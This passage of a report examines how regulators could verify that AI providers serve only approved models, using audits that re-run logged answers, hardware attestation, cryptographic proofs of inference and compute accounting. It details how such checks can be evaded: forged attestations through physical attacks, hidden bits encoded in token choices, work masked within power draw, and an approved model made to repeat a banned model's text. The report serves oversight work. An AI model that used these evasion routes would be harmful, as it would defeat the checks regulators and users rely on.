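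The re-run can take place inside the developer's building, so the weights never have to leave it. This matters because developers of closed models will object, with reason, to handing over weights worth billions of dollars when every additional copy is another target for thieves. Rinberg and colleagues describe a verification machine that needs almost no outside connection because it only reports scores. An auditor could check that the hash of the weights loaded there matches the one recorded at approval. When another company hosts the model, as Amazon does with Claude, the developer could run the audit itself, and would have its own reason to, because the same checks can reveal stolen weights and software faults.

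Two other designs keep the weights hidden from the auditor. In one, by Guo and colleagues, the provider publishes a hash of the weights, logs data on the model's choice at each token, and later proves that the approved model would have given nearly the same probabilities. The log takes up to about 1 KB per token, and serving slows by 1% or less. One check detected a different model in 42% to 99% of requests and 8-bit weights in 1.3% to 10.3%. Auditing a request took 400 to 900 times as long as normal inference, but very few requests need auditing. The analysis assumes that the provider cheats to save money. It excludes a provider that spends extra computing to serve a different model, which is the kind a list of approved models most needs to catch.

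*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that divides the model into blocks of layers. The provider records the numbers that pass between the blocks, and the auditor recalculates a selected block inside protected hardware. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces* puts the method's overhead at 14% to 83%, far more than that of logging a seed.

### Who pays and who audits

Karvonen and colleagues put the price of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, so re-running 300 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about a dollar, and re-running 3 million would cost roughly $10,000. Storage can cost more. A service that sends 1 TB of text a day produces about 250 billion tokens, at four characters per token. TOPLOC's records would add about 2 TB a day, and a log of 1 KB per token would add about 250 TB.

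Much of the remaining cost is engineering. Providers would have to record seeds, use a sampling procedure that the auditor can copy, and keep old software versions available. Many providers use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens at a time and the large one accepts or rejects them. This can make a service two to three times faster, but the provider must record how it chose each token. Karvonen and colleagues outline a way to check such a log but did not test it. Banning the technique would cost providers much more than the audit. Small hosts that use standard software would have less to build, since Karvonen and colleagues have published a version of their method for vLLM.

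Charging providers a licence fee for audits would be simple, but the regulator should choose the auditor. The December accord between the White House and AI companies has companies hire their own auditors, which means a company can replace an auditor that finds too much. The auditor also needs independent control of the random draw and the reference machine.

The problem is harder when governments audit each other's companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers re-running part of a country's declared work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, and calls this "a tall order". Domestic regulators have an easier task because a court can punish an auditor who leaks, but they still need a way to settle disputed results. *TAO* describes a method that sets an error tolerance for each operation in the calculation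 and narrows a disagreement to a single operation, which a judge's expert can recalculate with little computation.

### Answers missing from the log

An auditor who re-runs logged answers learns nothing about answers that the provider never logged. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the log is complete and accurate. An auditor can test part of this assumption by buying answers anonymously and checking that each one appears in the log, word for word. Customers could also check their own answers against the log if the provider sent a hash of the log entry with each answer.

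Neither check works if the provider and customer collude, since they can leave the banned model's answers out of the log or replace them with the approved model's. Catching them requires accounting for all the provider's computing.

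## Attested hardware and cryptographic proofs of inference

A log audit exposes some customers' conversations and requires a reference copy of the weights. A provider can instead prove which model produced an answer without handing over its logs or weights. It can run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that can produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software it has loaded. Or it can attach a mathematical proof to the answer that particular weights produced it.

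On current hardware, a well-configured trusted execution environment (TEE) slows inference by only a few percent. But researchers have forged attestations by tampering with the machine, and a provider can usually open its own machines. Cryptographic proofs don't require anyone to trust the hardware, but in November 2026 the leading systems still needed roughly 40 to 95 times as much computing as ordinary inference.

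### From start-up to signed answer

On an ordinary server, the operator can read and change anything in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) encrypts its memory with keys that the operator never has. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works for language models. A main processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP technology runs a confidential virtual machine, which is isolated from the rest of the server. Nvidia's Confidential Computing mode extends the protection to the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the model's arithmetic.

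Cai and colleagues built an endpoint of this kind for a small Llama model. As the machine starts, the processor hashes the core of the operating system and its start-up settings. Those settings include the expected hash of the disk, which a start-up program checks against the disk itself, so the measurement also covers the inference program. Before using the weights, the inference program hashes them and confirms that the hash belongs to the named model.

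The processor signs the measurement with its own key, and a chain of certificates links that key to Intel or AMD. The GPU produces a similar report, with certificates that link to Nvidia. A customer or regulator checks the signatures and compares the measurement with a published list. They should also send a random number for the processor to include in its report, because otherwise the provider could resend an old report from when the server was running software on the list.

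The customer now knows that an approved server exists, but not that it is the one answering. To let the customer check this, the software inside the TEE generates a key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory, and puts a fingerprint of the public key in the attestation. If the customer's connection uses that public key, only the software in the TEE should be able to read the prompt.

This step has a known weakness. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). None stopped an attacker from redirecting the customer to a compromised machine after the check had succeeded. The attestation identifies the software but does not establish where the server is.

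Finally, the software signs each answer along with the prompt and the hash of the weights. *AEX* (2026) proposes signing requests and answers in a way that still works when they pass through intermediaries. A router that shortens a prompt or repackages an answer can declare the change, so the customer can tell it apart from tampering. The travel company from the first section could then keep the signed answers from its chat assistant and show them to a regulator months later. The signature is only useful as evidence if the provider can't use the key freely, because, as *FlashProve-Next* points out, an ordinary signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

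### A list of approved hashes

A regulator could publish the hash of each approved weights file, along with the measurements of the serving software it accepts. China's CAC, for example, could add to its register the hash of each model that a listed service uses. Anyone can download an open-weight model and calculate its hash.

For a closed model, Cai and colleagues suggest treating the name as an alias for one hash, which shows that the provider uses the same file each time. Officials could confirm that it is also the file they tested by running their tests on an attested server and recording the file's hash. This would have let them check the restored Fable 5 against the version they had reviewed.

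The list should have separate entries for model weights and serving software. Suppose a regulator approves 200 models at three levels of precision, and five versions of the serving software. Separate entries would total 605 (200 × 3 + 5), while one entry for every combination would total 3,000. A security patch to the software would add one entry under the first approach and 600 under the second.

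| Change | Effect on the hashes | What the regulator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| New release or fine-tuned copy | New weights hash | Test it as a new model |
| Quantized version | New weights hash | Reproduce the file from the approved weights, then decide how much testing it needs |
| Update to the serving software | New software measurement | Review the change quickly enough not to delay security patches |
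| New system prompt or safety classifier | New configuration or classifier hash | Decide in advance which changes need review |
| Withdrawal of approval | None | Remove the hash and require providers to attest again at short intervals |

The system prompt and safety filters are hard to keep on an approved list because developers may change them often. For Fable 5's classifier, a regulator could let Anthropic sign new versions itself and publish each one's hash in a log, which officials would review afterwards. Anthropic could still fix problems quickly, but the regulator would be trusting the company to approve each new version of the classifier.

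The value of a matching hash also depends on how well the approved code was reviewed. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, notes that attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct". If the approved serving program could fetch a second model after start-up, a provider could run a banned model and still produce a valid attestation. Cai and colleagues therefore want the inference program to be open source, though the weights can stay private. Hosts that compete on the speed of their own serving software would dislike this, so a regulator might have to review their code confidentially.

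### The cost of running in a TEE

The measured slowdown varies widely. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights on one Nvidia H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) covers two other models on the same type of GPU. For *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues made one H100 switch repeatedly between models, loading and decrypting the weights each time. Asad and Grunseid used the newer B200.

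| Test | GPU | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, one request at a time | H100 | 15% |
| Cai and colleagues, 64 requests at once | H100 | 3% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | H100 | 18% and 21% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, switching between models | H100 | About 31% to 41% |
| Asad and Grunseid, well-configured software | B200 | Up to about 3% |
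| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | B200 | 30% to 40% |

Asad and Grunseid traced the slowdown to communication. In confidential mode, the GPU does arithmetic at its usual speed, but every command from the main processor travels over an encrypted channel and takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a test program that sent about 181 commands for each step of text generation, a step took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. When the program recorded the commands once and replayed them together, the step took only 4% longer. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a vendor of the technology, but they ran each test on the same machine with the protection on and then off, which makes the comparison fairly convincing. They did not test whether the protection is secure.

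A large provider with good engineers could therefore attest its servers with little loss of capacity, but a small host that runs standard software might lose a third of its capacity, which matters in a business with thin margins.

Some large companies already offer attested inference. Google's Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, combines AMD's SEV-SNP with a protected area on Google's own AI chips (TPUs), according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp also uses TEEs, and SC Media lists it among the services affected by the redirection weakness. Both services exist to keep users' messages private, but the same attestations could include a hash of the weights. A regulator would gain less from Google's attestations because Google both makes the TPUs and operates the service.

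Developers also have their own reason to want TEEs. Anthropic describes confidential inference as a way to protect users' data and prevent theft of model weights. A developer that lets another company host its closed model could make attestation a condition of the contract.

### Operators who can open the machine

In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on TEEs, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each uses a device placed between the main processor and its memory. According to SecurityWeek, WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on an older type of server memory, while TEE.fail works on the type that the latest Intel and AMD systems use.

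TEE.fail is the attack most relevant to a list of approved models. Its developers extracted attestation keys, some from fully updated machines that Intel's system still rated as trusted. With those keys they could also defeat Nvidia's GPU protection, "allowing attackers to run AI workloads without any TEE protections" (statement quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). A provider with such a key could run a banned model on an ordinary server and present a valid attestation for an approved one.

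*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a newer attack, in which a small device that takes minutes to install makes a server read old data as if it were current. The researchers used it to forge attestations on Intel's TDX, but its effect on AMD's technology was more limited. The device costs under $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

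Intel and AMD replied that DDRop falls outside the threats their products are meant to withstand, because the attacker needs physical access. They responded similarly to TEE.fail, and SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue mitigations for it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way the processors encrypt memory, and changing that requires new hardware, not just a software patch.

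The manufacturers' position is reasonable for the customers they had in mind. A bank that rents servers from Amazon mainly worries about other tenants, hackers and curious administrators, and Amazon's guards keep strangers away from the machines. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the design treats the cloud company as untrusted when it operates the software but trusted when it looks after the hardware, even though one company typically does both. A regulator can't make that distinction, because the provider is the party under suspicion and can take a machine apart in private, with plenty of time.

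The provider may not keep the machine in a normal data centre. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that attestation confirms that a chip is genuine but not where it is. The proposed remedy is for an organisation to vouch for the machine as well. That would help when a small host rents its servers from Amazon, because Amazon could confirm that the servers are in its building and that the host's staff have no physical access to them. If the provider owns the building, the regulator would need tamper-evident seals or an independent custodian. Surprise inspections alone might not be enough against a device that takes minutes to install.

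Researchers have also found flaws that attackers can exploit without physical access, some of which the manufacturer can fix. In April 2026, ETH Zurich disclosed a method that let a cloud operator forge AMD attestations using software alone, and AMD released firmware updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. Older chips can be harder to fix. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. A regulator would need a list of acceptable processors and firmware versions in addition to its list of models.

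Attestation is still useful despite these attacks. A host that secretly uses cheaper weights to save money is unlikely to tamper with hardware or buy stolen keys, and a forged attestation would be hard to pass off as a mistake. The attacks matter most when a provider has customers who will pay well for a banned model.

### Proving that committed weights gave an answer

A cryptographic proof replaces trust in the chip with mathematics. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the weights that binds it to those exact numbers. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, defines the claim to prove as

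y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the answer, W the committed weights, x the prompt, r the random seed and F the exact procedure for running the model. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof can check the claim without having the weights. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights beyond the fact that the claim is true.

This is possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check such products in the 1970s. Suppose a provider reports that A × B = C, where A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks a random pair of numbers, say r = (1, 3), and multiplies B by r, which gives (23, 31). Multiplying A by that gives (85, 193), and multiplying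 C by r also gives (85, 193). If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, multiplying C by r would have given (85, 196), and the checker would have caught the error because the two results differed.

For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the full product takes a trillion multiplications and the check takes 300 million. A wrong product passes only if r happens to hide the error, which is very unlikely if r comes from a large enough set of numbers. Modern proof systems extend the idea so that the checker needs only the commitment, not the tables, and one proof covers every layer of the model. Solberg puts a cheat's chance of succeeding at any one round of the Sable protocol at about one in 10³¹.

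The procedure F must give exactly the same result every time, but ordinary inference does not, because rounding varies between machines. Sable and similar systems therefore run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This version is close to the original but not identical. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in Solberg's test. For two Qwen3 models, the whole-number version scored within 1.6 points of the original on MMLU.

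Because of this difference, a provider can't serve its usual model and later produce an exact proof for a customer who asks for one. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports a test in which none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. The provider would have to serve the whole-number version from the start, and a regulator would have to approve that version much as it would approve a quantized one.

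*FlashProve-Next* avoids the problem by checking a random sample of the steps in ordinary inference and allowing for rounding in each. But at the default settings, a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Lowering this limit from just under half to 10% takes about 6.6 times as much proving work.

### How much a proof costs

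Until recently, proofs were too slow to be useful. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-weight model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* measured an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds on a model of that size. The paper's method produces a proof in milliseconds, but each proof reveals and checks only the values along a path through the network, so it provides much weaker evidence about any one answer.

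On November 2, 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, which it developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100. Sable came out the same month. The figures below are from Solberg and from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

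| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second at 4,096 tokens |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 141 MB at 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
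| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The ratios in the table have different baselines. Anthropic compared proving with the time a standard server takes to read a text. Writing a text takes several times longer, so the ratio to writing an answer would be lower. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to recover a closed model's weights. This rules out Sable for closed models like Claude, but not for open ones. The company Attestable has announced 53 to 77 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, but Infobae notes that Attestable has not released its code.

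FlashProve's main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, though the researchers found no measurable loss of speed when they checked every token. Its proofs don't cover random sampling, and Solberg points out that if a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes because it is valid for the shorter reply. Sable covers both sampling and the stopping point.

A regulator could require proofs for only a random sample of answers. If a provider had to commit to all its answers and then prove one in 1,000, chosen at random afterwards, FlashProve's overhead would be about 7% to 9% of ordinary GPU time. As in a log audit, 300 checks would usually be enough to catch a provider that gets 1% of its answers from another model. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, 300 proofs would cost about $19. The auditor would still see the sampled prompts and answers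 but would not need a copy of the weights, which is an advantage over re-running logged answers when the model is closed.

The commitment needs as much care as a weights hash. Ticong notes that customers must get it from a trusted party, because a dishonest provider could publish the commitment of the wrong model. Anyone can recalculate Sable's commitment from the public weights. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights, so officials would have to test the model through an endpoint that supplied proofs and then record the commitment. Each FlashProve commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests, so a service with a billion requests a day would need more than 60 new ones daily. The regulator would want evidence that each covered the approved weights.

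### Who could require them

According to Infobae, Anthropic lists regulators who want only approved models served among the possible users of FlashProve. Anthropic has not announced plans to use the system in its own services, and it describes the published code as an unmaintained research artifact. Sable is also a research prototype. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a conference about verifying AI, calls real-time proofs for leading models "an increasingly plausible prospect in coming years". For now, a regulator could realistically demand only attestation from a large service, along with proofs for samples from open models.

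Government buyers are the most natural place to start, since they can write the requirement into a contract. GSA could require a vendor's host to attest its servers, and the agency's software could reject answers without a valid signature. This would replace the chain of declarations that GSA's current clause relies on. Routers and app stores could apply the same check to everyone who sells through them. Cai and colleagues see provider adoption as the main obstacle, and voluntary adoption seems likely only where a customer cares about privacy or a developer wants to protect its weights.

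A rule requiring attestation from all hosts would take longer to introduce because some have older equipment. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs support confidential computing, but a host with older GPUs could not attest the part of the machine that runs the model. According to *FlashProve-Next*, attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips either, though Google's private service suggests that this is no longer quite true of TPUs. A regulator could give such hosts a few years to replace their equipment and audit their logs in the meantime. Cryptographic proofs place fewer demands on the serving hardware because the provider can generate them afterwards on a different machine. FlashProve runs on one GPU with 80 GB of memory, in a server with about 290 GB of additional memory. The host would still have to serve the whole-number version of its model.

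Even attesting every listed endpoint would not reveal undeclared inference, and neither would cryptographic proofs of inference. If a provider uses 600 of its 1,000 GPUs for attested endpoints and runs a banned model on the other 400, the attestations from the 600 are all true but contain no information about the 400.

Officials could close the gap with chips that run only approved models, or by monitoring the whole facility. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes capturing network traffic throughout a facility and checking a random sample of it, partly to confirm that operators deploy only models on an approved list. Such a system would have to cover the 400 GPUs as well as the 600.

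## Accounting for all the computation in a data centre

If 400 of a provider's 1,000 GPUs are unattested, a regulator looking for a banned model on those 400 has to account for everything the provider's machines do, including unlogged work. Simple totals of computing and power would expose an operation that large, but they would miss a banned model running on a few GPUs, as would most of the more elaborate methods that researchers have proposed.

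Those methods come mainly from work on how countries could verify each other's compliance with AI treaties. Their designers assume a government that will spend heavily to cheat, whereas a national regulator deals with companies that it can inspect and take to court. But treaty researchers mostly want to detect secret training of powerful models, which occupies thousands of chips for months. Serving a banned model takes far fewer chips, so it is harder to detect.

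### Chips that run only approved models

Scher and Thiergart consider building the list into the hardware, so that AI chips would run only models approved by an authority. In their design, a small secure processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure, which destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The authority licenses each chip for a fixed period or amount of computing, and renews the licence only if, for example, snapshots of the chip's memory match the operator's records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that such processors could issue "receipts" showing which data a chip processed and how. The 400 undeclared GPUs would stop working when their licences ran out, even if inspectors never found them.

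Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that restrictions covering most chips would take two to six years to develop. The secure processor has to recognise a model, which is difficult because weights are numbers and running a model is mostly multiplication and addition. A provider could scramble a banned model's weights or pass them off as data for a physics simulation. The authority would have to approve every experimental model or exempt research, which would create a loophole. It would also gain the power to switch off any company's AI service.

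The same report describes a way to track models by splitting them. Ordinary data centres would run most of a model, and a monitored central facility would run a small but essential part, such as one layer. Nobody could get an answer without the central facility, so the authority would know about all of the model's use. Operators would also send in their prompts and answers, and the facility would re-run a small fraction in full to check that they matched. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this is one to five years away. The method depends on the missing layer being hard to reconstruct, so it can't work for an open-weight model, whose layers anyone can download. A provider running a complete copy of a banned model would never contact the facility.

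### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent sources of evidence, or layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself.

One layer uses security features inside the AI chips. A chip that starts only with approved system software could sign a certificate for every job it runs, and the software could stop the operator from deleting or skipping certificates. This would improve on current attestations, which cover only the machines a provider chooses to attest. It would need more secure chips than those now in use, because researchers have already forged attestations. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

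Two layers use separate devices, which a regulator could add to existing chips. One uses network taps to record a sample of the data that chips exchange, which inspectors would compare with what the declared work should produce. Tapping all of this traffic would require manufacturers to redesign the parts that connect the chips. The other layer uses sensors that measure power, heat or electromagnetic emissions. Inspectors would re-run some of the declared work and look for signs of undeclared work, such as declared jobs that seem needlessly slow or chips that draw more power than the jobs require.

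The remaining layers are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and intelligence gathering. Whistleblower programs suit commercial hosts because secretly serving an unapproved model takes engineers to load it, someone to find customers, and customers who keep quiet. A regulator could offer rewards and legal protection almost immediately. The programs are weak against a very small host, such as one with three employees who are all involved in the scheme.

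Baker and colleagues limit their study to operations that use thousands of chips for months. They say the separate devices suit cases where a small undeclared fraction of the computation is not a major concern. Under a list of approved models, though, even a small fraction can produce many answers. A data centre that can generate 173 billion tokens a day could use 5% of its capacity to produce more than 8 million answers a day, each 1,000 tokens long.

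### Fingerprinting everything that leaves the building

Someone training a model in secret can carry the result out once, but a provider serving a banned model has to send answers out all the time. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that taps every line between a data centre and the outside world. It would work as follows:

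1. The device sits just inside the point where the data centre removes internet encryption, so it handles readable prompts and answers.
2. It overwrites technical fields, such as port numbers, that a sender could use as a code. The new values are random numbers that the provider and regulator generate together, so neither can choose them. The device also releases the data on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a code too.
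3. It hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hash to the regulator, who records the time. Splitters in the optical fibre give the provider a copy, so it can check that no customer text is leaking out.
4. The provider stores all the text, with an index showing which prompts and answers each hash covers.
5. Later, the regulator picks hashes at random, and the provider sends the matching text to a secure facility. The facility rebuilds the packets and hashes them again. If the hashes match, this is the text that left the building at the recorded time. The facility then re-runs the approved model to check that it wrote the answers.

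Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. Two customers get answers of 120 and 70 tokens, one after the other. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. To account for that hash, the provider must produce both prompts, both answers and the exact point where the first answer ends and the second begins. As in a log audit, the number of checks needed doesn't depend on the volume of traffic. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a provider that misreports 0.1% of its records.

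A network tap that hashes outgoing text would catch a provider that gives a customer the banned model's answer but logs the approved model's answer, because the logged answer would not match the hash. The tap would also record traffic to and from other companies' servers, so a provider could not secretly forward requests to a host abroad.

The device has not been built, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a data centre with 100,000 GPUs might send out 320 gigabits per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, because commercial network equipment already hashes and rewrites traffic at 100 gigabits per second or more. In the worst case, a year of stored text would fill about 1,260 petabytes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that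 the hard drives would cost €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the provider would be keeping a year of everyone's conversations unless the regulator drew its sample daily, as in a log audit.

### What could still get out

The largest known leak is through the answers. Re-running tolerates small numerical differences, so a provider can sometimes choose between two acceptable tokens and encode a message in its choices. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the capacity of this channel at about 0.1 bits per token, based on the exfiltration study by Rinberg and colleagues. In a data centre with 200,000 GPUs at full load, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. A token from a typical vocabulary takes at most about 17 bits, so a colluding customer could receive roughly one hidden token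 for every 170 visible ones, or more with compression. That is slow but workable for someone who wants a banned model's answer to one important question. Software that gives identical results on every run would nearly close this channel.

Faking hardware failures is another channel, but it would carry only about 1,000 bits a day. A more practical trick is to run the banned model first, insert its answer into the hidden prompt of an approved model, and tell that model to repeat it word for word. The approved model then does write the text, and the re-run confirms this. The trick fails only if the provider has to declare all the text it adds inside the data centre and someone reads a sample of it.

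The design also assumes that data can leave the data centre only through the tapped lines. A provider could instead send data out over a radio link, through signals on the power cables or on a hard drive carried by an employee. The device doesn't limit what can be hidden in incoming data, so banned weights could arrive disguised as customers' uploads. It also can't detect a banned model whose answers stay inside the data centre, such as one that writes code for the provider's own engineers there.

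### Comparing reported answers with capacity

A regulator can do a rough version of this accounting with a calculator. Suppose an inspector counts 1,000 GPUs and assumes that each can write 2,000 tokens per second at full load, the rate that Cankaya and colleagues use for Nvidia's H100 generation. Suppose also that every model runs equally fast and the machines never stop. The capacity is then

1,000 × 2,000 × 86,400 = 173 billion tokens a day.

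The 600 attested GPUs can account for 104 billion of these, which matches the provider's report, but the other 69 billion are unexplained. The provider may say that its other 400 GPUs are spares, which is easy to check from its power draw. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of a facility with 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt per GPU. At that rate, 400 busy GPUs would add about 400 kilowatts to the provider's load. Idle GPUs draw much less. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports 63 to 96 watts for an idle A100, an older Nvidia model.

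Real hosts are harder to audit because demand falls at night, long prompts use computing without producing many tokens, and models run at different speeds. A 10% error in the assumed speed changes the estimated capacity by 17 billion tokens a day. A banned service that sent each of its 1,000 customers twenty 1,000-token answers a day would need only 20 million. A server with eight GPUs could generate that many in 21 minutes at the assumed speed, so comparing totals would not reveal the service.

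### Hidden work on busy machines

The provider could also spread the banned model's work across GPUs serving approved models. None of them would look idle, so an inspector would have to infer from a GPU's power draw whether it was doing more work than the provider had declared.

Kimpson and colleagues show why it is difficult to work out how much computation a chip has done from its power draw. Power draw depends on the number of operations per second, the energy each one takes and a base load. The energy per operation varies with the numbers being multiplied, and the provider controls those numbers. On an A100 chip, one 16-bit operation takes between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the base load is between 60 and 101 watts.

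Suppose the provider declares work at 30% of the GPU's peak rate of 312 trillion operations per second. Honest work at that rate could draw anything from 163 to 306 watts. A dishonest provider can arrange the declared work to draw 163 watts, use the other 143 on something else, and still show a plausible 306. The general formula for the hidden work that a meter can't rule out, as a share of the GPU's capacity, is

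β = min [ (h (r₁ − r₀) + P / F) / c , (1 − h) γ ]

where h is the declared share of capacity, r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, P is the uncertainty in the base load, F is the peak rate, c is the energy per hidden operation, and γ is how much faster the hidden operations run than the declared ones. The first term is the spare energy, and the second is the spare machine time.

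The hidden operations that use the least energy, at 0.51 picojoules each, multiply zeros and compute nothing useful. With the numbers above, the spare energy would be enough for hidden work of this kind equal to 90% of the GPU's capacity. Operations from a real language model layer took at least 2.53 picojoules each in the team's tests, which cuts the share to about 18%.

In Kimpson and colleagues' worst case over all possible declared loads, the hidden work equals 116% of the GPU's capacity. It can exceed 100% because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones. In actual paired runs, they hid work equal to 41% of capacity without drawing suspicious amounts of power. If the inspector could re-run the declared work and also read the GPU's clock speed, the worst case would drop to 34%, but nobody yet has a trustworthy way to read the clock of someone else's GPU. Under several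 more assumptions, including that the hidden work resembles the language model layers they tested, it falls to 5.9%. If that figure held for a whole facility, which they have not shown, a provider with 1,000 GPUs could still hide about 59 GPUs' worth of work.

The pattern of the current over time is more informative than the total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 GPU and trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work. The detector detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But an operator who secretly trains a model during the recording can make the detector miss training later. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind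 of disguised training, with no visible sign of a problem.

Under a list of approved models, the hidden work would be inference by an unapproved model, a case Kimpson did not test. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work by power draw, but a detector that only sorts work into types would not help, because a banned model answering questions is also doing inference. More encouragingly, when Kimpson's recordings left out the stage in which the model reads prompts, the detector flagged every sample of that stage, so the probe can pick up differences within inference. A commercial host would have to record dozens of models under changing loads, and hiding something probably becomes easier as the permitted work becomes more varied.

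### What a national regulator could demand

| Method | Readiness | Access required | Use for a regulator of commercial hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that run only approved models | Two to six years, as estimated in 2024 | A sealed device on nearly every AI chip | Unrealistic for chips already in use |
| One layer in a central facility | One to five years, as estimated in 2024 | Part of each model, plus prompts and answers | Closed models at most |
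| Certificates for every job | Needs more secure chips | Control of the chips' system software | Possible for future chips |
| Fingerprinting outside traffic | Design and a small simulation | Every outside line, physical surveillance, stored text | Large data centres used only for AI |
| Power signatures | Tested on one GPU | A probe on each GPU and witnessed recordings | Not yet |
| Chip counts, token totals and power meters | Available now | Hardware inventory, usage reports, power readings | Yes |
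| Whistleblower rewards | Available now | Contact with staff | Yes |

A national regulator can also use legal access in place of technology. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors can read the code that chips are running. Rival governments would hesitate to allow this, but a host's licence could require it. Inspectors could arrive unannounced, list the programs on a random set of GPUs, and hash the weights in memory. If a small host rents its machines, the regulator can compare the GPU-hours on the cloud company's bills with the tokens the host reported.

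A regulator could require a provider to switch off any GPUs it can't account for, and an inspector can use a power meter to confirm that they are off. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort between rival states because it would end the economic benefits of the chips. Within one country, a regulator could apply it to a few unexplained racks, and a provider that wasn't using those GPUs would lose little.

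Traffic fingerprinting would work poorly at a big cloud company like Amazon, because it is designed for facilities that mostly answer AI requests, and Amazon's data centres also handle websites, databases and video. Scher and Thiergart recommend housing AI chips separately for similar reasons, but requiring this would be expensive for companies that now keep them alongside other hardware.

### Models outside any domestic provider

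All of these methods require knowing where the data centre is. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres with more than about 10,000 H100s because their cooling equipment is distinctive. The cooling units for 1,000 H100s look like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable external cooling.

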